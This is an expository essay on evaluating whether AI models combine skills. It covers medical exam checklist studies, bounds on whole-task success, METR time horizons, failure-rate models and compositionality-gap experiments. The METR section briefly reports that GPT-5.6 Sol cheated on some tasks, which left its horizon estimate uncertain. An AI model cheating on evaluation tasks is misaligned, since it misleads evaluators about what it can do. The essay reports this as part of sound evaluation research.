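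In 1996 Regehr and colleagues tested 53 qualified doctors who were training as surgeons. Each doctor performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations, and two surgeons marked the performance at each station. One surgeon completed a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while the other gave only an overall rating. The reliability of scores across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the ratings that followed a checklist and 0.85 for the ratings alone.

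The ratings also contained information that the checklist scores did not. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in how far residents had progressed in their training. Adding the ratings from the surgeons who had filled in the checklists raised this to 71%.

Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) studied two psychiatry stations and reached the conclusion in their title, *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. One possible reason is that an experienced doctor who recognises an illness after three questions may skip the next five and lose the five checklist marks. To learn how experts' interviews differ from novices', Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*) filmed 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family medicine residents and 14 family doctors interviewing simulated patients.

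The conclusion from psychiatry did not hold widely. Wood and Pugh analysed 27 stations from three exams for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. They found only one station where ratings rose with training but checklist scores did not. Both rose equally at 13 stations. Psychiatric interviews may be unusual, because there are many good ways to conduct one and the order of questions depends on the patient's answers.

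The design of the checklist also matters. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* studied 45 physicians performing heart ultrasound scans. Both methods distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. Its items used a five-point scale, whereas most checklists record only whether the candidate did something. A graded item can distinguish a doctor who obtains a clear image from one who barely obtains a usable one.

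An unreliable checklist can make overall ratings look more distinctive than they are. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covers 144 candidates, the correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings was only 0.19. But the checklist had poor reliability, which lowers its correlation with any other measure, so the low figure is weak evidence that the ratings measured something extra.

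*Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* also notes that the ratings are open to subjectivity and bias. A surgeon may give a higher mark to a resident who seems confident, and senior residents may seem more confident whether or not they operate better. Ratings would then rise with training even if skill did not. High reliability doesn't rule out this bias, because a candidate who seems confident at one station will probably seem confident at the next.

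Regehr and colleagues also compared the scores with independent evaluations of the finished operations. The pattern was very similar, and ratings again did better than checklists. This makes it less likely that the surgeons were only rewarding a confident manner. Their ratings probably captured some expertise that the checklist missed, though Wood and Pugh's results suggest that such gaps are uncommon at well-designed stations.

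These studies compare two ways of marking a whole task. Every resident carried out the complete procedure, so even a checklist could catch mistakes in one step that affected the next. Separate tests of suturing, anatomy and planning could not catch such mistakes.

### What carries over to AI

People usually learn related skills together. A pupil who can do calculus has also spent years reading questions, doing arithmetic and remembering instructions, and the same teachers, health and effort have affected all of these abilities. This is one reason subscores tend to correlate. A developer can train a language model intensively on one kind of problem without improving it as much elsewhere, so its skills may be much less even. Exam results can't show how closely benchmark scores correlate across models, so this has to be measured directly.

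Haberman's method works for any table of scores, but the usual result for people may not hold for models. In the worked example above, the same part passed with a correlation of 0.70 and failed with one of 0.95. If models' skills are less closely related than people's, a separate score will more often give information that the average doesn't.

Weaker correlations would also make it riskier to leave a skill out of the test. An examiner who sets the fencing problem does not first check that the pupil can remember the length of the fence for ten minutes, because nearly everyone who has reached calculus can. The calculus mark is therefore indirect evidence of that skill. A tester would need direct evidence that a model can keep track of such a detail through a long piece of work. A whole task can provide that evidence even if nobody thought to list the skill beforehand.

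Maturity has no close parallel in a model with fixed weights, but resits do. If a tester lets a model try each task five times and counts the best result, luck raises the score just as it raises a pupil's best mark from several attempts. Scores are comparable only if the models had the same number of attempts.

Programmers who review code written by AI must choose, as clinical examiners do, between a list of checks and an overall judgement. A list may miss a design fault that an experienced programmer would notice, but neat code and a confident explanation can impress a reviewer even when the program is wrong. Regehr and colleagues' comparison with the finished operations suggests having someone who has not seen the explanation judge how well the finished program works, then checking whether the list or the overall judgement better predicts that result.

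## What should the whole-task score be if nothing is lost in combining the parts?

A low score on a whole task is not by itself evidence of a missing skill. Suppose writing the clinic's appointment program takes five steps: reading the request, deciding how to store the bookings, planning the program, writing the code and checking it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has five chances to go wrong, and a single bad step ruins the program. To measure a combination gap, a tester first needs a prediction of the whole-task score that accounts for errors in the individual steps.

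### From step rates to a whole-task score

The program needs all five steps, so the rule is conjunctive. If the steps fail independently, meaning that failing one doesn't change the chance of failing another, the chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The average of the five rates, 90%, would be a sensible prediction under a compensatory rule. A tester who expected 90% here would report a 31-point gap for a model that loses nothing when it combines the steps.

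Steps may not fail independently, though. Suppose each of the five steps fails in 10 of 100 attempts. If no attempt contains more than one failure, 50 attempts fail and 50 succeed. If all the failures fall in the same 10 attempts, 90 succeed. Every other arrangement gives a score between 50% and 90%.

The same reasoning works for any number of steps. With n steps whose success rates are p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them succeed lies between

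max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − n + 1) and the smallest of p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.

The chance that at least one step fails cannot be higher than the sum of the steps' chances of failure, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ), which equals n − (p₁ + … + pₙ). The lower limit is 1 minus this sum, or zero if that is negative. The upper limit is the success rate of the least reliable step, because the whole task cannot succeed more often than that step does. Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet inequalities. In the example, the rates add up to 4.5, so the lower limit is 4.5 − 5 + 1, or 50%.

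Failures often cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the clinics send clear requests, on which the model never fails a step, and half send confusing ones, on which it gets each step right 80% of the time. Its average on each step is still 90%. It completes all the clear requests and 33% of the confusing ones, or 66% overall. This is higher than the 59% we would expect if failures were independent.

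Real agents show strong clustering. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, which evaluates AI models, reports how an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If the agent had had a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

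### Scores outside the range

If the clinic model completes only 35% of its programs, either at least one step went wrong more often in the whole task than in its own test, or the task required something the tester had left off the list, such as deciding what to do first.

A score of 95% would also be outside the range, and the model must then have sometimes succeeded without getting every step right as tested. It may have used another method, perhaps adapting an existing booking program instead of designing one, or it may have corrected a mistake later. A step can also be easier in context, if the clinic's request contains a hint that the separate test lacked.

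The lower limit is much less useful on long tasks. With ten steps at 90%, it drops to zero, so no score is low enough to prove that anything was lost. With ten steps at 99%, the range is 90% to 99%, and a score of 80% would be evidence of a loss. The lower limit is above zero only if the failure rates of the steps add up to less than 100%. A score slightly outside the range may be due to chance if the test had few tasks.

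A score inside the range does not show whether anything was lost in combining the parts. A model that scores 59% may have lost nothing, or its failures may cluster so strongly that it would have scored 75% if one step had not become harder in the whole task. To find out, the tester has to record which steps failed in each attempt.

### What an average hides

A second model gets four of the steps right every time and the fifth only half the time, so it averages 90%, like the first. It will complete exactly 50% of its programs, because both limits are 50%. When steps fail independently, a model with a given average does best on the whole task if its success rate is the same on every step, so an uneven model will do worse than its average suggests.

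But the second model is easier to fix. If its developer repairs the weak step, or the clinic has a person do it, every program will work. Perfecting one step of the first model raises its score only from 59% to 66%. This difference is visible in the separate step scores, but not in the averages or the whole-task scores of 59% and 50%.

### Recovering from mistakes

So far, failing any step has meant failing the whole task. Suppose instead that the first model notices and repairs half its failures at each step, perhaps because the scaffold runs code tests and returns the error messages. Each step then succeeds 90% of the time at first and another 5% after a repair, for a total of 95%. The chance of completing all five steps rises from 59% to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

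| | Five steps at 90% | Four steps at 100%, one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Average step rate | 90% | 90% |
| Whole task, if steps fail independently | 59% | 50% |
| Possible range | 50% to 90% | 50% |
| After perfecting one of the weakest steps | 66% | 100% |
| After repairing half the failures instead | 77% | 75% |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that asking a model to reconsider its answers can also spoil correct ones, and recommends recording both repaired errors and spoiled answers. If checking repairs half of the first model's failures but spoils 5% of its correct steps, the model's success rate per step is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.05, or 90.5%. It then completes 61% of its programs, barely more than without checking.

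Clustered failures could produce a score of 77%, so that score would not show that the model had recovered from any errors. It would take a score above 90% to rule out the possibility that the model completed the task only when it got all five steps right, at the rates measured in the steps' separate tests.

### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

Multiplying step rates also affects how progress looks over time. The table shows five successive models on a short task and a long one. Each model is five percentage points better than the last at every step.

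| Success rate per step | Whole task of 5 steps | Whole task of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 31% | under 0.1% |
| 84% | 42% | under 0.1% |
| 89% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 94% | 73% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |

The step rate rose steadily across the five models, but anyone who looked only at the 50-step scores would conclude that the first three could not do the task, the fourth could hardly do it, and the fifth had suddenly learned how.

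In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this kind of reasoning to challenge reports of "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. They argued that many of the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replotted results on continuous measures and found mostly smooth improvement, but accepted that some jumps might be real.

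Later experiments found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability each model gave the correct answer, which allowed partial credit. Performance still began to rise only when a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained to do addition from different random starting points. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error.

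*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the claim that changing the measure makes the jumps disappear. On tasks such as modular arithmetic, it finds jumps that the choice of measure does not explain. So a sudden rise in a whole-task score is weak evidence of a new skill unless the tester has also measured the steps.

### Do steps get harder in a long task?

The calculations so far assume that the fortieth step of a task is no harder than the same step in a separate test. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues studied long tasks using models with and without "thinking", the written reasoning some models produce before they answer. They supplied the knowledge and the plan, so the models only had to carry out the steps. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, earlier errors raised the error rate on later steps in models without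 thinking. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed relatively stable.

Mistakes that make later mistakes more likely need not lower the score on a task that requires every step. Suppose a model gets each of five steps right 90% of the time until its first mistake, and 50% of the time after that. If it cannot repair mistakes, it still completes 59% of its tasks, because any attempt affected by the lower rate has already failed. But the average accuracy of its steps falls from 90% to 83%. A tester who measured each step's accuracy during these runs and multiplied the five figures would predict a whole-task score of only 38%. The extra mistakes do matter if the task gives partial credit or the model can recover.

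Steps might instead become harder before anything has gone wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this by giving models the same steps in a shorter and a longer task. The model started with a number and two lists, and at each step had to multiply its latest result by the next entry in one list and add the next entry in the other. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, and Zhao ran 100 such pairs eight times at each length.

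In the first experiment, with the open model Qwen3-8B, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but only 573 did when it continued to step 48. Results were worse in the longer version for 65 of the 100 pairs and better for 17. The same effect appeared in three further experiments with new sets of tasks. In one of these, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the task continued to step 96.

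Most of the loss on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists in the prompt. When Zhao kept the lists at 48 entries, changing how many results the model had to produce made little difference. On gpt-oss-20b the longer lists accounted for about half the loss. We can't tell from this design whether the models had trouble finding the right entry in a longer list or made mistakes because their reasoning was also longer.

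The bounds test can also be applied to Zhao's third experiment, because Qwen3-8B did the second half as a separate task too, starting from the correct result of step 24. The reported figures imply that it completed the first half alone in at least 70% of runs and the second half alone in roughly 83% or more. If both rates had held in the full task, it would have completed all 48 steps in at least 53% of runs. It actually completed them in about 30% at most. Both halves needed the same skills, so the score fell because the steps became harder in the longer task, not because the model lacked a skill.

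The experiments used artificial arithmetic tasks, and both models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, which may lose less accuracy as tasks get longer. The results show that success rates on single steps can fail to hold in longer tasks, but not how often this happens in practical work.

### METR's time horizon

Practical tasks rarely divide into equal steps that a tester can count. METR instead measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve of each agent's success rate against human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

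A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes humans, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Putting many short tasks together does not make a long one. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

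METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The paper attributed the rise partly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that by March 2026 the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

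The interval is wide because the suite has few tasks that are hard enough. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June, the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR treated cheating. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

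The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Horizons on METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizon estimates based on METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for internal research tasks. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on another index, but only very large errors in that step could explain the whole difference.

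### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human work that a task contains. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. If T₅₀ is that horizon, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

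0.5^(t / T₅₀).

This is the independence rule from the five-step example, applied to minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

The rule also implies that the horizon at a success rate p is ln(p) / ln(q) times the horizon at a success rate q, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 80% horizon should therefore be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of all two-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of less than two minutes.

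Ord checked the first prediction against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizons were then 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives METR's March 2026 figures as about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. The prediction lies between the two ratios, so this comparison is too noisy to count for or against it.

Agents that repair a fixed share of their mistakes soon after making them can still fail at a constant rate. Ord took the constant rate as a sign that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but it is also consistent with this kind of recovery. In the five-step example, repairing half the failures raised each step's success rate from 90% to 95%, and the whole-task score was still the product of those rates. Such repairs lengthen the half-life without changing the shape of the curve.

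The model fit people less well. They completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts that they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that humans might be better at correcting earlier failures, but noted that pooling results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

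In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. A more general formula, the Weibull distribution, adds a number k to describe how the failure rate changes. The chance of success becomes

0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. When fitted to METR's data, k came out below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gives typical values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans, which lead to quite different predictions:

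| Length of task compared with the 50% horizon | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter as long | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The same | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times as long | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Predictions for very reliable work differ even more. With k at 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon would reach 99% success only on tasks of about six seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

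Zhao showed in November that the falling failure rate may be an illusion. Suppose that half the tasks of any length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's failure rate never changes during a task. It completes 50% of the easy four-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 28% overall. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, the agent would complete 28% squared, or 8%, of eight-hour tasks. Instead it completes 13%, nearly all of them easy. A tester who looked only at the overall curve would think that the failure rate fell as the task went on.

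Repeated runs can help settle this. In the example, the agent's chance of succeeding in both of two separate runs of the same four-hour task is also 13%, because two four-hour runs carry the same total risk as one eight-hour run. If the failure rate rose during a task, the second half of the eight-hour run would be riskier than the first, so the agent would be more likely to succeed in both short runs than in the long one. It would be less likely to do so if the rate fell.

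Zhao applied a version of this test to METR's results and found no evidence of a falling rate in any of the main analyses. In METR's original suite, the results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models. In the newer suite, they pointed to a rising rate for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test, using pairs of runs from different batches. But when Zhao used only the newer suite's tasks with measured human times, the evidence was not clear for any of the ten leading models.

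Even a clear result would depend on the assumption that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, and Zhao's list experiments contradict that assumption. An eight-hour task may give an agent more files and longer instructions from the beginning, so every step is harder than in a four-hour task. The agent would then fail more often on long tasks even if its failure rate stayed constant within each one. METR's data record only whether a run succeeded in the end, so they mostly can't separate this effect from a change in the failure rate during a task. Zhao recommends that testers also record whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, on tasks of different lengths that begin the same way.

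## Can a model have each skill and still fail to combine them?

A model can have each skill and still fail to combine them, although the clearest evidence comes from small models. Researchers test each skill alone and then test the skills together on matched content. If a model does well on the separate tests but badly on the combined one, a missing skill cannot explain the failure.

### Two facts in one question

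To name the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death, a model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Some models can answer both halves of such questions separately but fail when they are combined. Press and colleagues named this failure the "compositionality gap" in 2023, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

A model may answer a question that joins two real facts without combining them, if its training data contained the answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) ruled this out by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models did well on questions joining two of these facts when they wrote out the steps, but failed when they had to answer immediately. They could answer correctly without writing out the steps if one of the two facts was real.

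Newer models do better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on questions that join several facts, without letting them write out any steps before answering. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also got 34% of the three-step questions right, but no model did much better than chance on four steps. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning can't be turned off, so there is a small chance that hidden reasoning sometimes raised its scores.

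Part of the remaining difficulty is recalling the facts. Claude Opus 4's score rose to 52% on facts that Greenblatt expected to be better known. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly.

Combining facts without writing out the steps seems to need a large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It then gave each model three people's birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and asked for a birth year. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

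### Several skills in one answer

*Skill-Mix* (2023) tests whether a model can use several language skills in one short text. One example asks for three sentences about duelling that illustrate self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. The test's 101 skills make about 79 million possible sets of five, so a model cannot have seen most of them in training. GPT-4 could combine five or six skills reasonably well, while LLaMA-2-70B-Chat struggled with three. Both models are old, so their scores do not show what current models can do. The length limit also makes larger combinations harder, because a text with five skills can have only four sentences.

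*Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) makes a more exact comparison using school mathematics. It joins pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. In one pair, the model works out that six female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, then uses six as the volume of one locker to find the volume of another. The paper compares each model's score on 1,200 pairs with the product of its scores on the separate problems, which is the expected score if errors on the two problems are independent.

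Most models fell short of the prediction. Within a model family, the cheaper model's shortfall was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive one's, though the two did similarly well on single problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, solved over 80% of a benchmark of difficult school competition problems but fewer than 60% of the pairs.

Leaked test questions do not explain the gap, because most models did about as well on versions with changed numbers. Some models made more mistakes on the first problem when the second was also in the prompt, and overlooked words such as "each" or "a month". Others solved the first problem but then did worse on the second than when it stood alone. Putting an unrelated problem first did little harm, so the difficulty came mainly from having to use the first answer in the second problem. The gap remained even though the models wrote out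 their reasoning.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-V3.1. Another model divided 354 harder mathematics problems into steps. Each tested model tried each step alone, then the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with the list plus the answers to those steps. On 33% to 48% of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every tested step at least once in eight attempts but never solved the whole problem, even when given the steps and their answers.

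These percentages overstate the failure to combine. Excluding problems where another model found grading or formatting errors lowers them to between 24% and 37%. Some of the lists also omitted a necessary step. Wang and colleagues never tested the final step alone, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model that had all the earlier answers may therefore simply have lacked the skill for the last step. They also selected problems on which an early version of Qwen3-8B could do the steps but not the whole, so the percentages do not apply to mathematics problems in general.

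The best direct evidence comes from a single problem. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, solved both steps in all eight attempts. When it was then given the answers to both steps, it still failed the whole problem eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved it in six of eight attempts. Such cases may be uncommon. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the step answers for 18 problems they had labelled as genuine failures to combine, it solved 16 of them at least once.

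### Skills learned separately

In November 2026, researchers at INSAIT in Sofia and nine other institutions reported a much larger gap in *When Skills Fail to Compose*. They taught models new skills without changing the models' weights. Each skill was a "soft prompt", a block of 20 rows of numbers that replaces a written instruction at the start of the input. To combine two skills, they inserted both blocks in order.

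One group of six skills transformed strings of digits. The "shift left" skill moves the first digit to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. The "swap pairs" skill then exchanges neighbouring digits, which gives 66747328. Another six skills edited the name or the total in a record. The researchers always supplied the right skills in the right order, so the models never had to select or order them.

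They tested every combination in two ways. In the one-call test, the model received both blocks and had to give the final answer. In the two-call test, it applied one skill and wrote the result, then applied the other skill to that result in a new prompt. The table shows average accuracy over 27 ordered pairs of digit skills and 20 to 30 ordered pairs of record edits, with three separately trained sets of skills.

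| Task and model | One call | Two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100.0% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100.0% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

The 88.2% includes one skill that the 7B model had failed to learn. Without the set of skills containing it, the figure is 98.1%. Every pair of digit skills scored significantly lower in one call than the product of the two skills' separate scores. Using two calls also gave the model more computation and took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from writing down the intermediate result.

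The researchers had trained each of these same digit skills alongside other digit operations that the models could already do, and the new skills combined almost perfectly with those operations. When a new skill was paired with one of them, median accuracy in one call was 100% in both orders on all four models.

The researchers tested whether a skill adapts to its partner's operation or to the particular block that performs it. On two Qwen models, they retrained each skill next to the blocks for other new skills, and median accuracy reached 98.0% and 95.3%. When they replaced each partner with a separately trained block for the same operation, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though every replacement scored at least 90% alone. The original partner and its replacement would have scored about the same on a unit test.

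The skills were also sensitive to position. In 63 of 66 cases, a skill that worked alone almost stopped working when the researchers left an empty gap of 20 positions between its block and the input. Retraining the skills with filler text in between made them much more robust, but on the smallest Qwen model, adding a second skill still suppressed the first in 73 of 81 cases. On two of the four digit models, a block of random numbers with the same length and scale did far less damage than a trained skill, so something about the trained skill itself must have interfered. The researchers looked for a common cause inside the models and did not find one.

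Repairing a combination could damage the individual skills in it. After the researchers adjusted one skill using eight examples of the combination, its median accuracy when used alone fell to between 0.9% and 23.0%. That accuracy stayed at 88.9% or above when they also rehearsed the skill's original task, which doubled the number of examples. In a further test on the smallest Qwen model, repaired skills averaged 90.4% on the combinations used for the repair, but 10.4% when they followed a skill left out of the repair.

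An average over both orders can hide a failure in one of them. Berthon and colleagues reported earlier in 2026 that skills stored as soft prompts could combine without further training. Using their method and model, the researchers at INSAIT got 44.0% to 89.8% in one order but only 12.5% to 13.6% in the other. The average over both orders fell within the range that Berthon and colleagues had reported.

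The models in these experiments have at most about 7 billion weights, the tasks are artificial, and no model wrote out its reasoning within a call. The skills were also stored as soft prompts, whereas agents usually receive skills as text or code. Given written procedures with worked examples instead, the 7B model came within 10 points of its two-call accuracy on 17 of 29 pairs of record edits. The near-zero scores therefore show that a model can succeed at each skill separately and still fail to combine them, but they are a poor estimate of how often this happens with ordinary skills.

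### Practising every part

Ordinary training, which changes a model's weights, can leave a similar gap. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, trained Qwen3-8B to work out the position after a chess move, using two notations. FEN is a compact line of letters and digits, in which 3Pn3 means three empty squares, a white pawn, a black knight and three more empty squares. The other draws the board as a grid, which the model handled much better. A good method for a position in FEN was therefore to convert it to a grid, make the move, and convert the result back.

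A model trained on this whole procedure got 91.2% of positions exactly right. Models trained on the three parts, but never on the whole, got 0.3% or 0.4%. On average, their wrong answers had only about 64% of the board's eight rows correct. A move changes at most two rows, so a model that copied the original position would have got at least 75% of rows right. Kim and colleagues do not report these models' scores on each part after training, so we cannot calculate an exact combination gap.

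Training on the separate skills did help when a model also trained on the whole task. In the main experiment, where the task was to find the best move, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on grids rose from 20.6% to 22.6% when it trained on legal moves and next positions as well as best moves. Without the extra training, Kim and colleagues needed about three times as many best-move examples to get a similar gain.

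Putting examples of the separate skills in a prompt can even make a model worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on tasks marked by symbols. An asterisk before two words meant "give their opposites" and a hash sign after them meant "swap them", so with both symbols "Rich Humble" became "Proud Poor". Each prompt contained examples of the two simple tasks, and most also contained examples of the combination.

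More examples of the combined task raised accuracy, but more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the examples of each simple task increased from 2 to 30. The models often performed only one of the two tasks, and the more examples of a task they saw, the more often they performed that one alone.

Adding the intermediate result to the combined examples raised accuracy for seven of the models and lowered it for five. A model could write out two steps and still get one wrong. Given "Grow Respect", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect", but then applied both operations to that instead of only swapping the words, and ended with "Respect Grow". When Liu and colleagues also labelled each example with the step it belonged to, 11 of the 12 models did better than they had without written steps, so part of the difficulty was knowing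 which skill to use at each step.

### When do skills combine well?

Skills combine more easily when each acts on a separate part of the input. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, gave models examples of two simple tasks and then a question that needed both. Llama-2-70B was almost perfect at capitalising words and adding one to numbers as separate tasks, and it got 97% when it had to do both, turning "684 cat" into "685 CAT". It was also perfect at capitalising words and swapping their order as separate tasks, but got only 37% when it had to do both to the same pair of words.

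No example had shown what the two symbols meant together, so some of these failures may be due to an unclear instruction. When the examples showed the combination, Llama-2-70B capitalised and swapped the words with 100% accuracy. The record-editing experiment avoided this problem by stating the order of the skills in its prompts, and its results show a similar pattern. With written instructions, the 7B model nearly matched its two-call accuracy on 16 of the 18 pairs that edited different fields. It did much worse on all six pairs where the order of the edits affected the result.

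Practice on some combinations can also carry over to others. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on Skill-Mix texts that GPT-4 had written. The training texts combined only literary and rhetorical skills. The test used other skills, such as logic and physical knowledge, which the model had practised only one at a time. The table shows how often the model's texts got full marks.

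| Training texts | One skill | Two skills | Three skills | Four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% |
| One or two skills each | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% |
| One to three skills each | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% |

Practice on single skills nearly doubled the score on one skill but hardly changed the score on three. If a model that scores 87% on each skill lost nothing in combining them, it should get at least 61% on three skills, even if its errors on the three skills never overlapped. It got only 5%. Having to fit three skills into two sentences may explain some of the loss, but the model trained on combinations faced the same limit and succeeded on three skills about seven times as often.

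### Learning to combine through reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem and is rewarded for a good result, whereas in supervised training it learns to imitate worked answers. Some researchers think that reinforcement learning only makes a model use its existing methods more often. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this by asking models to predict the results of string transformations. They concluded that the models acquired new skills by composing old ones.

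*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports this conclusion with an artificial system of symbols, in which the researchers knew everything the model had learned before reinforcement learning. After they trained it by rewarding only correct final answers, the model could solve new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

Whether a model learns to combine skills can depend on what it practises. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on single mathematics skills raised accuracy on those skills above 69% in many cases, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compares practice on single operations with practice on chains of them, using tasks such as inserting items into a data structure. Practising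 single operations gave only marginal gains on chains, while practising chains improved both.

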